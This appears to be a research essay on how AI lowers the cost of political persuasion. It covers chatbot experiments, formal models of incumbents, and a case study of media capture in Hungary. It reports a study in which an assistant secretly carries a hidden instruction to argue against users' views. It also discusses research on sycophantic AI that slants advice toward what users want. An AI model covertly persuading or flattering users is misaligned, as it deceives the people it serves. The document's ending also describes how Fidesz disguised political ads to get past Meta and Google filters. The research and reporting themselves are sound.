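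Incumbents also need people to act, and a change of opinion is a poor guide to whether they will. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that asked 14,779 British adults to sign a real petition with their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Of the chatbot versions tested, the one told to argue from facts about the issue changed opinions the most but raised signing the least.

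Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that in the United States, a chatbot promoting a candidate raised the stated likelihood of voting among that candidate's own supporters by two to three points. An incumbent with many supporters who often don't vote may therefore gain more from using AI to get them to the polls than from using it to win over opponents.

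### The price of a persuaded voter

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) included the cost of finding an audience in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They first ran two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. In one, a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher each raised support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state residents pay, by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points five weeks later. In the other, the chatbot did no better than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

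The cost per persuaded voter is the cost of one contact divided by the change in support that it produces. Campaign practitioners told the researchers that an advertisement that viewers cannot skip on YouTube costs about $50 per thousand views, or five cents each. But people ignore advertisements in real life more than they do in a survey, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the 5-point effect would survive. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues chose 1%, because campaigns usually have tiny effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. The sum is then

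$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.01) = $100 per persuaded voter

For chatbots they tried three ways of finding people, and assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive.

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising the chatbot on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment to each person | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paying members of Prolific, a survey site | $2.39 | $48 |

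At these prices, persuading one million voters would cost $48–74 million with chatbots and $100 million with advertisements, a saving of 26–52%.

Whether chatbots save money depends almost entirely on how much of each method's effect is assumed to survive outside a survey. With the researchers' other figures, an advertisement's cost per voter is $1 divided by the share of its effect that survives. At the median expert's estimate of 14%, that is about $7, far below any of the chatbot prices. Chatbots are cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 2% of their effect while chatbots keep all of theirs. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that assuming chatbots keep their full effect may favor them, since the people recruited through Meta behaved differently in conversation from the survey participants.

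Neither recruiting people through Prolific nor advertising a chatbot on Meta could realistically persuade a million people. Prolific has about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes. On Meta, fewer than one in a hundred people who saw the advertisement exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. The researchers estimate that the advertisement would yield 57,000 votes if half of American adults saw it. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million viewers and yield about 21,000 votes.

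Cheaper AI would barely change these prices, because the chatbot accounts for only five cents of each conversation. If it were free, the cheapest persuaded voter would cost $47 instead of $48. A more persuasive chatbot would lower the price much more, since doubling the effect halves it. Newer models have larger effects, but nobody has repeated the calculation with them. The calculation also uses the effect after five weeks, so it is little help in estimating the price of persuading voters through conversations held long before an election.

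Some people may also resent AI persuasion. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described campaign contacts to 1,800 people in each of the United States and the United Kingdom. People found contact by an AI less acceptable than contact by a human, saw it as more threatening to their freedom to decide, and thought less of the organization behind it. Contact that openly aimed to persuade had similar effects. In the survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that admitted to being an AI was as persuasive as one that pretended to be human. Disclosing the use of AI may therefore reduce goodwill toward a campaign without making its arguments less persuasive.

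### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

An incumbent could avoid paying for conversations by influencing a chatbot that people already use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this in ordinary use. They built their own assistant, with web search and voice conversation, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Only 4,423 enrolled, about one in 1,100. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the assistant, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups.

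For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. Another 1,106 used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

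The hidden instruction limited the assistant to one mention of basic income per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it came up naturally, as in a discussion of jobs or taxes. The researchers chose the subject because few Americans have firm views on it and it relates to many everyday topics. They expected nearly everyone in the group to encounter it.

After five weeks, the assistant had mentioned basic income in conversations with only a third of the group. The researchers then added an economic news story to every user's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, the share had reached only 60% by the end, and basic income came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

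| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in support for or against a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's opinions vary. The hidden effect is barely distinguishable from zero, with a margin of error from 0 to 0.069.

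Low exposure explains only part of the gap. The researchers estimate an effect of 0.068 among people the hidden arguments reached, which is less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The hidden mentions were also short, typically 54 words in a conversation compared with 212 in the open one. The two models were capable of persuasion, since in a separate test that required people to discuss basic income, they moved opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations.

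People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to say that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the others did, and used it about as often. A company whose assistant tried harder to persuade users would probably lose more of them, and a government that pressed the company to do this would have to overcome its commercial interest in keeping them.

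The experiment also gives a cost for hidden persuasion when the sponsor has to pay people to use the chatbot. Each participant could earn up to $32 for conversations over the eight weeks. If one in 100 participants changed their opinion, each changed opinion would cost up to about $3,200, though the true effect could be several times larger or zero. A company with millions of existing users would pay almost nothing, so control of a popular chatbot is worth more to an incumbent than control of a new chatbot.

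It is unclear how far these results apply to a real incumbent. Velez and colleagues tested a single issue that few people care much about, and they expect even smaller effects on polarized issues. The payments probably led people to have more conversations than they otherwise would have. On the other hand, the platform was new to its users, so they had less reason to trust it than an assistant they had relied on for years. Participants had also agreed to a study that might expose them to persuasion. The researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, but training can also make a model more persuasive.

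The tenfold gap also overstates the advantage of open persuasion, because the researchers measured its effect minutes after the conversation. If that effect faded as fast as in the British experiments, about 40% of it, or 0.14 standard deviations, would remain after a month, which is still four times the hidden effect. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey four weeks later to measure how long both effects lasted, but canceled it because the hidden effect was so small.

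The researchers also did not control what else people read. A participant who heard a one-sided argument could find the other side in a newspaper, on social media or from another chatbot. No experiment has tested whether the same argument would work better in a country where the main television channels repeat it, or would add nothing to what viewers have already heard.

### Which costs fell, and what a government can do about reach

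AI has reduced the cost of production to almost nothing, for articles and now for conversations. The cost of reach has hardly fallen, because it is mostly the price of human attention. Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect that most people will go on following little political news, and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits. (Velez is also one of the authors, so this is not an independent second opinion.)

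It is unknown whether AI makes silencing cheaper. Chen and colleagues suggest that flooding social media might be cheaper than using chatbots, but they did not test this. None of these experiments measured whether AI-written posts can bury a damaging story.

AI could make covert manipulation either easier or harder to detect. Replacing staff with software leaves fewer people who could leak, but parts of the instructions given to DC Weekly's model ended up in what the site published. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders can detect it by regularly asking the same questions and comparing the answers. These checks protect a country only if someone is free to run them and publish the results.

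A campaign has to buy attention, but a government already has some because people must deal with it to pay taxes, claim benefits, renew documents and enroll children in school. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, economic problems came up in only 1.8% of conversations. In an official chatbot for benefits or taxes, nearly every conversation would give the government an opening to praise its policies, and citizens could not easily switch to another service. No published experiment has tested persuasion in such a service, and people may be more suspicious of a government's chatbot than of a private one.

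Governments also have more time than campaigns, which last months. An incumbent can repeat a message for years, and this might make up for effects that fade within months. Hackenburg and colleagues say their 2026 experiments leave open questions about repeated conversations.

A government can change what reaches people from other sources, as the governments of Peru, Russia and China did, and it can press companies to change what their chatbots argue for. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, each candidate's chatbot took some votes from the other side, so when both sides have equally good AI, much of its effect should cancel out. An incumbent who can stop the rival's chatbot from reaching voters keeps the whole gain. Cheap persuasion therefore most helps governments that can already silence their opponents.

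## How cheaper persuasion changes a leader's choices in formal models

The experiments measure what persuasion costs and how many people it moves, but not how a leader would respond if the cost fell. Economists use formal models to study that. In *Polarization by Design*, Kunievsky (2025) starts from the falling cost of persuasion and works out what distribution of opinion a government would want if it could change opinion cheaply.

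### How far an incumbent will move opinion

In Kunievsky's model, the ruling group faces a choice between two policies in every period. Circumstances determine which one it wants, and it does not know which it will want next time. It gains H if it gets the policy it wants, but it needs the support of at least half the public. (Kunievsky calls the ruling group an elite, but it has nothing to do with the informed elite in Guriev and Treisman's theory. "Incumbent" is clearer.)

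The incumbent can shift public support by x in either direction at the same cost, c(x). This cost is convex, meaning each extra point costs more than the last, because the people who are easiest to persuade come first.

Suppose only one period is left. If most people already support the policy, the incumbent does nothing. If they don't, the cheapest remedy is to raise support to exactly half, since anything beyond that costs more and gains nothing. The incumbent pays for this only if the cost is below H. The furthest it will move opinion is therefore the distance Δ at which

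c(Δ) = H

If c(x) = k·x² and H = 1, then Δ = 1/√k. At k = 100, the incumbent will move support by up to 10 points, enough to win from 40%. At k = 25, it will move support by up to 20 points. At k = 4, the limit is 50 points, enough to make a majority for a policy that nobody supported. Quadrupling the stakes H doubles Δ, as does cutting k by three-quarters.

AI has not yet cut k by nearly that much, because k includes the cost of getting messages to voters. A free chatbot would lower the estimated cost of persuading an American voter by only about 2%. Cutting k by 2%, from 100 to 98, would extend the incumbent's reach from 10 points to 10.1. A chatbot that persuaded twice as many people for the same money would be equivalent to cutting k from 100 to 25.

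### Why a lone incumbent prefers a divided public

An incumbent that expects to stay in power also cares where public opinion will be when it next changes which policy it wants. Suppose k = 25, the incumbent is equally likely to want either policy next period, and it values next period as much as this one. The policy it wants now has 60% public support.

Suppose 60% of voters support an incumbent's preferred policy, but there is an even chance that the incumbent will soon want the opposite one. If it leaves opinion alone, a reversal would require bringing support down to 50%, which would cost 25 × 0.1² = 0.25, so the expected cost is 0.125. If it instead spends 0.028 now to reduce its own majority to about 57%, the expected cost of a later reversal falls to 0.056, for a total of 0.083. Weakening a majority that agrees with it therefore reduces the incumbent's expected cost by a third.

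Kunievsky proves that a single incumbent under majority rule never moves opinion further from an even split, and keeps it there once it is evenly split. Kunievsky calls this the polarization pull. Polarization here means only that the public is evenly divided, not that the two sides hate each other.

Kunievsky also proves that cheaper persuasion speeds up the drift toward an even split. But the proof holds the future value of each level of support fixed, although cheaper persuasion also makes later reversals cheaper and so gives the incumbent less to insure against. In the example the two effects cancel, and the incumbent aims for about 57% whatever the value of k. Cheaper persuasion does make the incumbent willing to weaken larger majorities, only up to about 62% at k = 100, but up to about 74% at k = 25 and even unanimous support at k = 4. In Kunievsky's simulations, which recalculate future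 values for each cost, incumbents also intervene over a much wider range of opinion as persuasion gets cheaper.

AI may also improve forecasting, which can have the opposite effect. An incumbent that is confident it will keep wanting the same policy has less reason to insure itself against a change in its preferences.

### Rivals who take turns

Democracies usually have more than one group that can win power. In the second version of the model, two rivals with opposite aims take turns governing, and each can reshape opinion while in office.

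An evenly split public is now dangerous for today's incumbent, because the rival can tip it cheaply tomorrow. The rival will reverse any majority within Δ of one-half, the distance at which a reversal costs the rival as much as it gains. The incumbent can therefore try to push support out to ½ + Δ. Support at ½ − Δ is also protected from reversal, so the incumbent may move it there instead.

Suppose today's incumbent has 55% support for its preferred policy, with the other assumptions unchanged. If it does nothing, it gains 1 now and nothing next period, when the rival gets its way. If it moves to the refuge, it pays the cost of moving and gains an expected 0.5 next period, because the rival cannot reverse the policy there, and that policy will suit the incumbent half the time.

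| k | Where the refuge begins | Cost of getting there from 55% | Payoff from moving to the refuge | Payoff from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 25 | 70% | 0.56 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 1 |

Cheaper persuasion makes the refuge harder to reach because an existing lead covers less of the distance to it. A five-point lead covers half the distance at k = 100 but only a tenth at k = 4. From an even split, reaching the refuge costs exactly H however low k is, because the rival's reach grows as fast as the incumbent's.

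Kunievsky's long-run simulations show the same pattern. When persuasion is expensive, opinion can settle where one side has a large and stable majority. When it is cheap, neither side can protect its majority and opinion drifts to an even split. At intermediate costs, either outcome is possible. For a democracy, losing stable majorities matters more than the drift to an even split. If 65% of voters support independent courts, a government that wants to weaken the courts won't find it worth changing their minds when the cost of persuasion, k, is 100, but it will when k is 25.

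The model does not show that such a government will prefer manipulation to governing well. The rivals take turns in office on a fixed schedule, so persuasion cannot keep anyone there. The equations also fit an honest government that explains a good policy to a doubtful public.

A small extension adds the choice between governing better and persuading. Suppose that an incumbent needs 10 more points to be re-elected. Gaining y points by governing better costs 100·y², and gaining x points by persuasion costs k·x². The cheapest mix gets a share of 100/(100 + k) of the points from persuasion, which is half at k = 100, 80% at k = 25 and 96% at k = 4. So as persuasion gets cheaper, this incumbent does less to govern well. But the calculation assumes that persuasion works equally well whether or not the government is doing a good job, which is not the case in Guriev and Treisman's model.

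### Does cheaper propaganda lead to more silencing?

In Guriev and Treisman's model, propaganda and silencing critics reinforce each other, which suggests that leaders should gain more from silencing critics when propaganda is cheaper. Guriev and Treisman were not writing about AI, so applying their result to it is an inference, but one that can be checked using their equations.

The table uses the earlier example, in which a good year leaves an incompetent leader 10 units to spend and complete censorship costs 20, but lowers the price of fully convincing propaganda from its original 20. The payment the elite demands for staying quiet is proportional to the chance that the propaganda convinces people. Where the leader could rely on either payments or censorship, the table lists the one more likely to work.

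| Price of convincing propaganda | Spending on propaganda | Spending on silencing | Chance of surviving a good year | How sure citizens are that a surviving leader is competent, after a lean year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 7.5 (payments) | 13% | 89% |
| 10 | 1.4 | 8.6 (payments) | 14% | 88% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 (censorship) | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 2 | 8 (censorship) | 40% | 71% |
| Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 10 (censorship) | 50% | 67% |

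The inference holds, but not simply. When the price of propaganda halves from 20 to 10, each unit of censorship becomes twice as valuable to a leader who relies on censorship. But that leader would still split the money evenly between propaganda and censorship, so the higher return does not increase spending on censorship. Below a price of about 8.6, the elite's silence is so expensive that the leader does better by censoring critics than by paying them, as Guriev and Treisman predict. Below 5, the leader can buy complete conviction and spends everything left over on censors. Once propaganda is almost free, the chance of survival depends entirely on how many critics the leader can silence.

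Laws that protect the press therefore become more important as propaganda gets cheaper, but they also have to cover bribery of the elite. If courts raised the cost of complete censorship from 20 to 200, a leader who combined it with free propaganda would stay in office only one time in 20. But the leader could go back to paying the elite, and would then stay in office one time in six.

Whether propaganda and the silencing of critics reinforce each other depends on how citizens judge their leader. In an extension by Guriev and Treisman, messages sometimes reach the public garbled, and the economy can be middling as well as good or bad. When living standards are low, the leader may still need both convincing propaganda and quiet critics. When they are middling, either may be enough, so the two are substitutes. A government with a passable record might therefore respond to cheaper propaganda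 by leaving critics alone, while one in trouble would silence them. Peru and Russia fit the idea that propaganda works only when critics are silent, but they do not test it, because in neither did the price of propaganda fall sharply while everything else stayed the same.

### Citizens who discount what they hear

One reply to the fear of cheap propaganda is that a convincing message becomes weaker evidence as the price falls, and citizens who know this trust it less. The last column of the table shows this effect. In the example, the message still persuades them, because it leaves a two-in-three chance that the leader is competent, compared with an even chance for a newcomer.

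Citizens discount propaganda they know is cheap, and this has a stronger effect in the version of the model where the economy can take any value between its worst and best. The leader there chooses how much to take from living standards. When propaganda gets cheaper, an incompetent leader spends less on manipulation in total and leaves citizens better off, because citizens want to see more real income before they believe the message. Guriev and Treisman point out that this is the opposite of what the leader's costs alone would suggest.

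But that result requires citizens who understand the leader's incentives. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) examines what happens when only some citizens do. In its model, an AI has more information than its user, and its objective combines accuracy with how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice toward what the user would like to believe.

Sophisticated users expect the AI's bias and correct for the predictable part. They still learn less, because the AI's messages also respond less to the facts. Suppose a chatbot rates hospitals 10 points too high. A user who knows this can subtract 10. But if it gives 70 both to a hospital that deserves 60 and to one that deserves 40, the user can't tell from the ratings which is better. Naive users underestimate the AI's incentive and mistake its agreement for information. Their political preferences therefore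 distort their beliefs about facts, and they become more polarized and radical. The harm is greatest when what users want to be true differs from what they already believe.

Government propaganda serves the government rather than the reader. It slants the same way for everybody, which should make it easier to correct for if people know its source. When propaganda is covert, even careful citizens lack that knowledge and behave like naive ones.

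There is some evidence that people adjust for a familiar bias. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they leaned, and some then discussed the decision with an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. Even so, among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the AI ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who didn't. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the conversations would move people further apart.

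Conlon and Schwardmann also tested a more slanted AI, which was 59 percentage points more likely to raise a supporting argument. It made people's views converge less than the ordinary AI did, but it did not push them further apart than having no conversation. Their explanation is that users allow for the flattery they are used to and are influenced by anything beyond it. People who used AI less often were also less likely to converge, which fits this explanation.

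These were mostly economic decisions, and nobody was trying to win votes. If the finding carries over to politics, an incumbent would gain from a new slant until people got used to it, and would then have to increase it or hide it better. The British conversations about politics give less reason to expect people to adjust, since participants were poor at telling when their partner had made things up. Citizens may learn that a source is biased without being able to tell which of its claims are wrong.

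### Rivals with the same tools

In Kunievsky's model, only the governing side can persuade, on the grounds that it has far more influence than the opposition. Cheap AI may narrow that gap. According to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, from the American think tank AEI, campaigns with little money may no longer face the same disadvantage.

Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, give both sides a voice. Each citizen forms an impression of how strong the regime is:

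impression = true strength + propaganda − counter-propaganda + noise

Citizens take this impression at face value and join an attack on the regime if it seems weak enough. Some partisans attack regardless, and neither the regime nor the opposition knows how many. Neither side spends money on propaganda if the regime is very strong or very weak, because the outcome is then almost certain. Near the point of collapse, however, the regime stops its propaganda while the opposition increases its own. The opposition also produces more propaganda when the benefit of toppling the regime is high relative to the cost of messages, so cheaper messages should help it most when the regime is vulnerable.

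The regime gives up because the model sets its gain from holding on equal to its strength minus the size of the attack, and that gain is zero at the tipping point. A leader who expects prosecution after leaving office would lose a great deal at that point and would go on fighting. The model also has no censorship, so the regime cannot stop the opposition's messages. It can still reduce them indirectly, since the opposition communicates less when citizens have more to lose by protesting.

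### When living standards fall

In Kunievsky's model, a leader can reach any level of support by spending enough on persuasion. In Guriev and Treisman's basic model, an incompetent leader always loses office after a bad year, even if propaganda is free, because citizens can see their own living standards. The odds in the table apply only to good years. If an incompetent leader has a good year 30% of the time, the chance of surviving any one year is about 4% when convincing propaganda costs 20 and 15% when it is free, so even with free propaganda the leader usually loses office.

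Real incumbents have more room to manipulate voters than this, because voters who notice that they are poorer still have to decide whom to blame. Guriev and Treisman suggest that a foreign threat can make propaganda more believable by helping a leader escape blame for a weak economy. In the model, this has the same effect as cheaper propaganda, including the shift from bribery to censorship. Russia's media closures in 2022 fit that pattern, though the war also gave the government much more to hide.

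*A theory of informational autocracy* (Guriev and Treisman, 2020) assumes that manipulation also uses up money that could have raised living standards. If AI makes manipulation cheaper, an incumbent can manipulate as much as before and have more money left for voters. That weakens one of the signs, low living standards, by which citizens might have recognized a bad leader.

### The assumption that the evidence challenges most

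Field evidence conflicts with several of these assumptions. Persuasion can backfire, for example, as free access to TV Rain appears to have rallied some of the Russian government's supporters. But the evidence conflicts most with Kunievsky's assumption that opinion stays where the incumbent puts it. If opinion will drift back before the next decision, an incumbent has no reason to pay to split the public evenly or to build a majority that its rival can't overturn.

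In the British experiments, only about 15% of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months. If the same share of any change in support lasts until the next period, the incumbent with 60% support would weaken its majority by less than one point instead of more than three. The refuge also disappears, because at k = 100 an incumbent starting from 55% would have to raise support by 33 points for 5 of them to last, at a cost of about 11 for a policy worth 1.

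Influence may last longer when it comes from years of schooling or a captured press, which repeat the message and keep out opposing views. Kunievsky counts schools and mass media as tools of persuasion, and the long-run results are more plausible for them than for a chatbot. The simpler result about Δ holds even if the change in opinion does not last beyond the vote. An incumbent a few points behind shortly before an election has a reason to spend on persuasion to close the gap, and cheaper persuasion lets it close a larger one.

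## Hungary, 2010–2026: media capture, an AI-made campaign and a defeat

Before Hungary's parliamentary election of April 12, 2026, Viktor Orbán's government was trailing in independent polls, but it had cheap AI tools and the support of most of the country's media. In the formal models, an incumbent in that position has a strong reason to spend on persuasion. Orbán's party, Fidesz, used AI-generated content more heavily than any EU party had before, and it lost by almost 20 points.

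Fidesz captured the media as an elected government inside the EU, long before AI could help. It turned to AI at the end of its rule, when it had the outlets and the money but was losing its ability to reach people online.

### The regulator and public broadcasting

In 2010 Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change the constitution alone, and passed a new media law. The law created a regulator whose five-member Media Council awards radio frequencies and can block media mergers. Parliament elects the council's members for nine years by a two-thirds majority, which normally forces a government to agree on names with the opposition. Fidesz had enough votes to choose them alone, and according to *Media Capture Monitoring Report* (Nemeth, 2024), it filled all five seats. When the council's president resigned in 2021, before the end of the term, Fidesz picked a successor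 whose own term runs past two elections.

The law also allowed very large fines for newsrooms, which the government agreed to soften after the EU became alarmed. *The Art of Media War* (2022), by the independent Hungarian news site 444, calls those clauses bait, because the government gave them up and kept the powers that later mattered.

The council used those powers on mergers and frequencies. In 2011 it blocked a merger between two foreign newspaper publishers, Axel Springer and Ringier. The publishers had to sell many of their titles, and investors friendly to Fidesz ended up with a large part of the market. Between 2018 and 2021, 75% of radio tenders went to stations that served Fidesz's interests. Courts could do little about this because they can annul a council decision but cannot replace it with their own. In 2023 the council made 1,093 decisions and faced 11 new lawsuits.

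Fidesz needed even less effort to control public broadcasting. After the 2010 election the public broadcasters dismissed more than 1,600 journalists and other staff in several rounds. A single state fund, which the Media Council oversees, now makes the programs for all the public channels. In a leaked recording from 2019, an editor told staff that the institution did not support the opposition and that anyone who disagreed should resign. During the 2022 campaign, public television gave the opposition's candidate for prime minister five minutes of live airtime, the legal minimum, and then broadcast long extracts from a speech by Orbán. Taxpayers paid for the programs, and the law obliges cable companies to carry the public channels free of charge at the top of the channel list, which gave them much of their reach.

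### Paying for coverage with advertising

Montesinos had to pay Peru's broadcasters in secret. A government can pay media companies openly by buying advertising, because ministries and state companies have ordinary reasons to advertise. Those reasons also make favoritism hard to prove. For example, a state lottery that moves its advertising budget to a pro-government newspaper may only want to reach that newspaper's readers.

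*Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2017) compares advertising by state-owned firms, such as the lottery and the utilities, with advertising by large private firms from 1994 to 2016. If both only want customers, their spending should follow readership. The paper also examines what happened to this spending when the government or an outlet's owner changed. Most of the right-wing media at first belonged to Lajos Simicska, Orbán's college roommate, and his business partners.

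| Event | What the share measures | State-owned firms | Private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidesz returns to power, 2010 | *Magyar Nemzet*, Simicska's daily, out of all advertising in it and the main left-wing daily | 43% to 91% | Followed circulation |
| Fidesz returns to power, 2010 | Billboards Simicska's group had bought in 2009 | Under 30% to as much as 93% | Stayed under 30% |
| Simicska's partner buys the free tabloid *Metropol*, 2011 | *Metropol*, out of advertising in daily newspapers | Under 20% to over 50% | Stayed under 20% |
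| Simicska falls out with Orbán, 2015 | *Magyar Nemzet* and *Metropol* together | Over 60% to under 20% | Little change |

Over the whole period, right-wing governments shifted state firms' spending toward *Magyar Nemzet* by 37 percentage points relative to private firms. Under left-wing governments, state firms' spending roughly followed the market.

The *Metropol* purchase is the hardest to explain as ordinary business, because the paper's audience, commuters who picked it up free in subway stations, did not change in the month it changed owners. *Censorship without censors* (2014), by the Hungarian watchdog Mérték Media Monitor, shows a similar pattern over a longer period. *Metropol*'s share of state advertising in dailies rose from 12.8% in 2008, under a Swedish owner, to 49% in 2012. The billboards rule out another innocent explanation, that the government simply liked the newspapers'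 conservative values, because billboards carry no articles.

The billboards also helped Fidesz at elections. In the 2010 and 2014 campaigns, Fidesz placed 31 percentage points more of its billboard advertising on Simicska's sites than private firms did, and other parties placed 22 points less. Szeidl and Szucs infer that Simicska gave Fidesz discounts and rationed space for its rivals.

To find out what the government got from the newspapers, researchers listed corruption scandals and counted the articles that mentioned one. After Simicska's fallout with Orbán, the share of such articles in *Magyar Nemzet* rose by 1.25 percentage points compared with another right-wing daily that he didn't own. That left it with about 70% more corruption coverage than the other paper. In 2016, a businessman with ties to an ally of Orbán's bought Origo, one of the two largest news sites. Its share of corruption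 stories then fell by 1.65 points compared with its main rival, and state firms' advertising moved toward it by 49 to 61 points.

Szeidl and Szucs (2021) estimate that both conviction and money lead media owners to run coverage friendly to the government. They add that state advertising also changes who owns the media, because it makes an outlet worth more to a pro-government buyer than to anyone else.

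They also estimate that giving a friendly owner one dollar through advertising cost the government about $1.90. In Besley and Prat's model, a loss that large (a high τ) can make an incumbent give up on capture. Fidesz did not give up, probably because the state bore the loss rather than the party.

Later records suggest that the waste grew. A freedom-of-information lawsuit by the investigative group Átlátszó forced the release of a list of nearly 400 campaigns that the prime minister's office bought between 2020 and early 2024 for 188 billion forints (about €519 million). Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026) examined three pro-government papers on the list. Advertising experts told Telex that the weekly *Demokrata* charged at least ten times a realistic price, even after a 50% discount, and that one campaign in *Magyar Hírlap*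 cost about 15 times too much. *Magyar Hírlap* charged the same when it had 10,000 daily readers as when it had 100,000. The office provided roughly half of each publisher's revenue. At those prices, the government was mostly paying to keep the outlets in business, although the money was budgeted as advertising.

### From one friend to one foundation

Relying on a single media owner was risky for Fidesz. On one day in February 2015, several senior journalists resigned from *Magyar Nemzet*, some of whom later joined the state media, and its owner, Simicska, insulted the prime minister in interviews. Simicska kept his newspapers, and *Magyar Nemzet* became critical of Fidesz. The party then spread its support among several owners who had no direct business ties to one another, which Szeidl and Szucs compare to divide and rule.

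On November 28, 2018, the owners gave 476 outlets to a new foundation, known by its Hungarian initials as KESMA, according to Medvegy's *Orbán's Media Empire Unlawfully Given Green Light*. bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government decree hinders antitrust inspection of giant right-wing media holding* (2018) put the outlets' combined revenue at 55 billion forints (€170 million). Owners rarely give away businesses of that size. These owners may have held the outlets on the party's behalf, or the outlets may have been worth little without state advertising.

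A week later the government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which exempted it from competition law, and the Hungarian Competition Authority announced that it would not investigate. In December 2019 the Budapest High Court confirmed that the authority had no power to examine the merger, but ordered it to reissue its decision in a different form.

Besley and Prat's model implies that media capture is cheaper when there are fewer owners, and Fidesz had brought hundreds of outlets under a single foundation. A foundation also has no proprietor who can fall out with the prime minister and take the newspapers with him, as Simicska had. Telex reports that the group employed some 2,000 people and cost about 50 billion forints a year, most of which came from state-funded advertising.

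By 2025 Fidesz directly or indirectly controlled roughly 80% of Hungary's media, according to an estimate cited by NYU Law. Hungary had fallen from 23rd in the World Press Freedom Index in 2010 to 68th. The Media and Journalism Research Center (2025) found that an EU media freedom law had changed none of the main arrangements by November 2025.

However, the 80% figure is a poor guide to audiences. *Demokrata*'s site had about 15,000 readers a day, while Telex, an independent site, had 45 times as many. At their peak, the three papers on the list together reached perhaps a quarter of the audience of the leading news sites. In Trombetta and Rossignoli's model, an incumbent can safely leave some outlets free when most voters don't follow them, but Fidesz left some of the most-read outlets free.

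### How Fidesz lost its paid audience

Online advertising let Fidesz reach people who never opened its newspapers. Political advertisers in Hungary spent €10.6 million on Google and Meta in the first nine months of 2025, eight times as much as in the Czech Republic, which had an election that year. Government agencies, Fidesz politicians, friendly media and proxy groups spent €9.2 million of this, or 87%. These figures come from *The Houdini Ads* (Hunyadi, Krekó and colleagues, 2025), a study by the Budapest think tank Political Capital. Péter Krekó, who directs the think tank, remembers political advertisements about Ukraine's president or gender surgery interrupting every YouTube video he watched with his children.

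Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU on September 22, 2025, and Meta followed on October 6. Both were responding to an EU regulation on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, which took effect on October 10. It required detailed disclosure but did not ban such advertising, and the companies chose to leave the market.

Their exit probably restrained Fidesz more than the regulation alone would have. Teczár (2026) interviewed Krekó and Ágnes Urbán, who directs Mérték, in *Why were Russian disinformation, government propaganda and AI-generated campaigning ineffective*. Urbán pointed out that Hungary's parliament had not put the regulation into effect, so nobody could have enforced the disclosure rules there. Fidesz still had the money, she said, but could no longer spend it as effectively.

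In terms of Kunievsky's model, AI had cut the part of the cost of persuasion that comes from making content, but two American companies had just raised the much larger part, the cost of reaching people. Fidesz had captured the regulator, the broadcast frequencies and the newspapers, but it had no power over these companies and could not exempt itself from their platforms' rules by decree.

### Getting around the ban

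Most political advertising disappeared, and the largest buyers stopped or toned down their messages. Fidesz and its allies often found ways around the filters.

Some of the methods were crude. According to Telex's *Google didn't anticipate Fidesz not declaring their ads as political* (2025), Google listed several advertisements for Fight Club, Fidesz's network of online activists, under "telecommunication" and "corporate", with a Polish company as the sponsor. In January 2026, 14 of Fidesz's 106 district candidates placed 181 advertisements on Facebook. Meta recognized 19 of them as political and took them down, according to Lakmusz's *Despite Meta's ban, Fidesz candidates successfully posted 162 political ads on Facebook* (2026). The government also ran a Facebook version of one of its street billboards that was nearly identical but left out the face of European Commission president Ursula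 von der Leyen, apparently because Meta's filter checks for politicians.

AI made it easier to disguise political advertising. In one advertisement, probably made with AI, a cartoon fox warned animals living on the banks of the river Tisza about a coming property tax. Tisza is also the name of the main opposition party, so any Hungarian adult would have understood the message, but Meta's filter failed to detect it.

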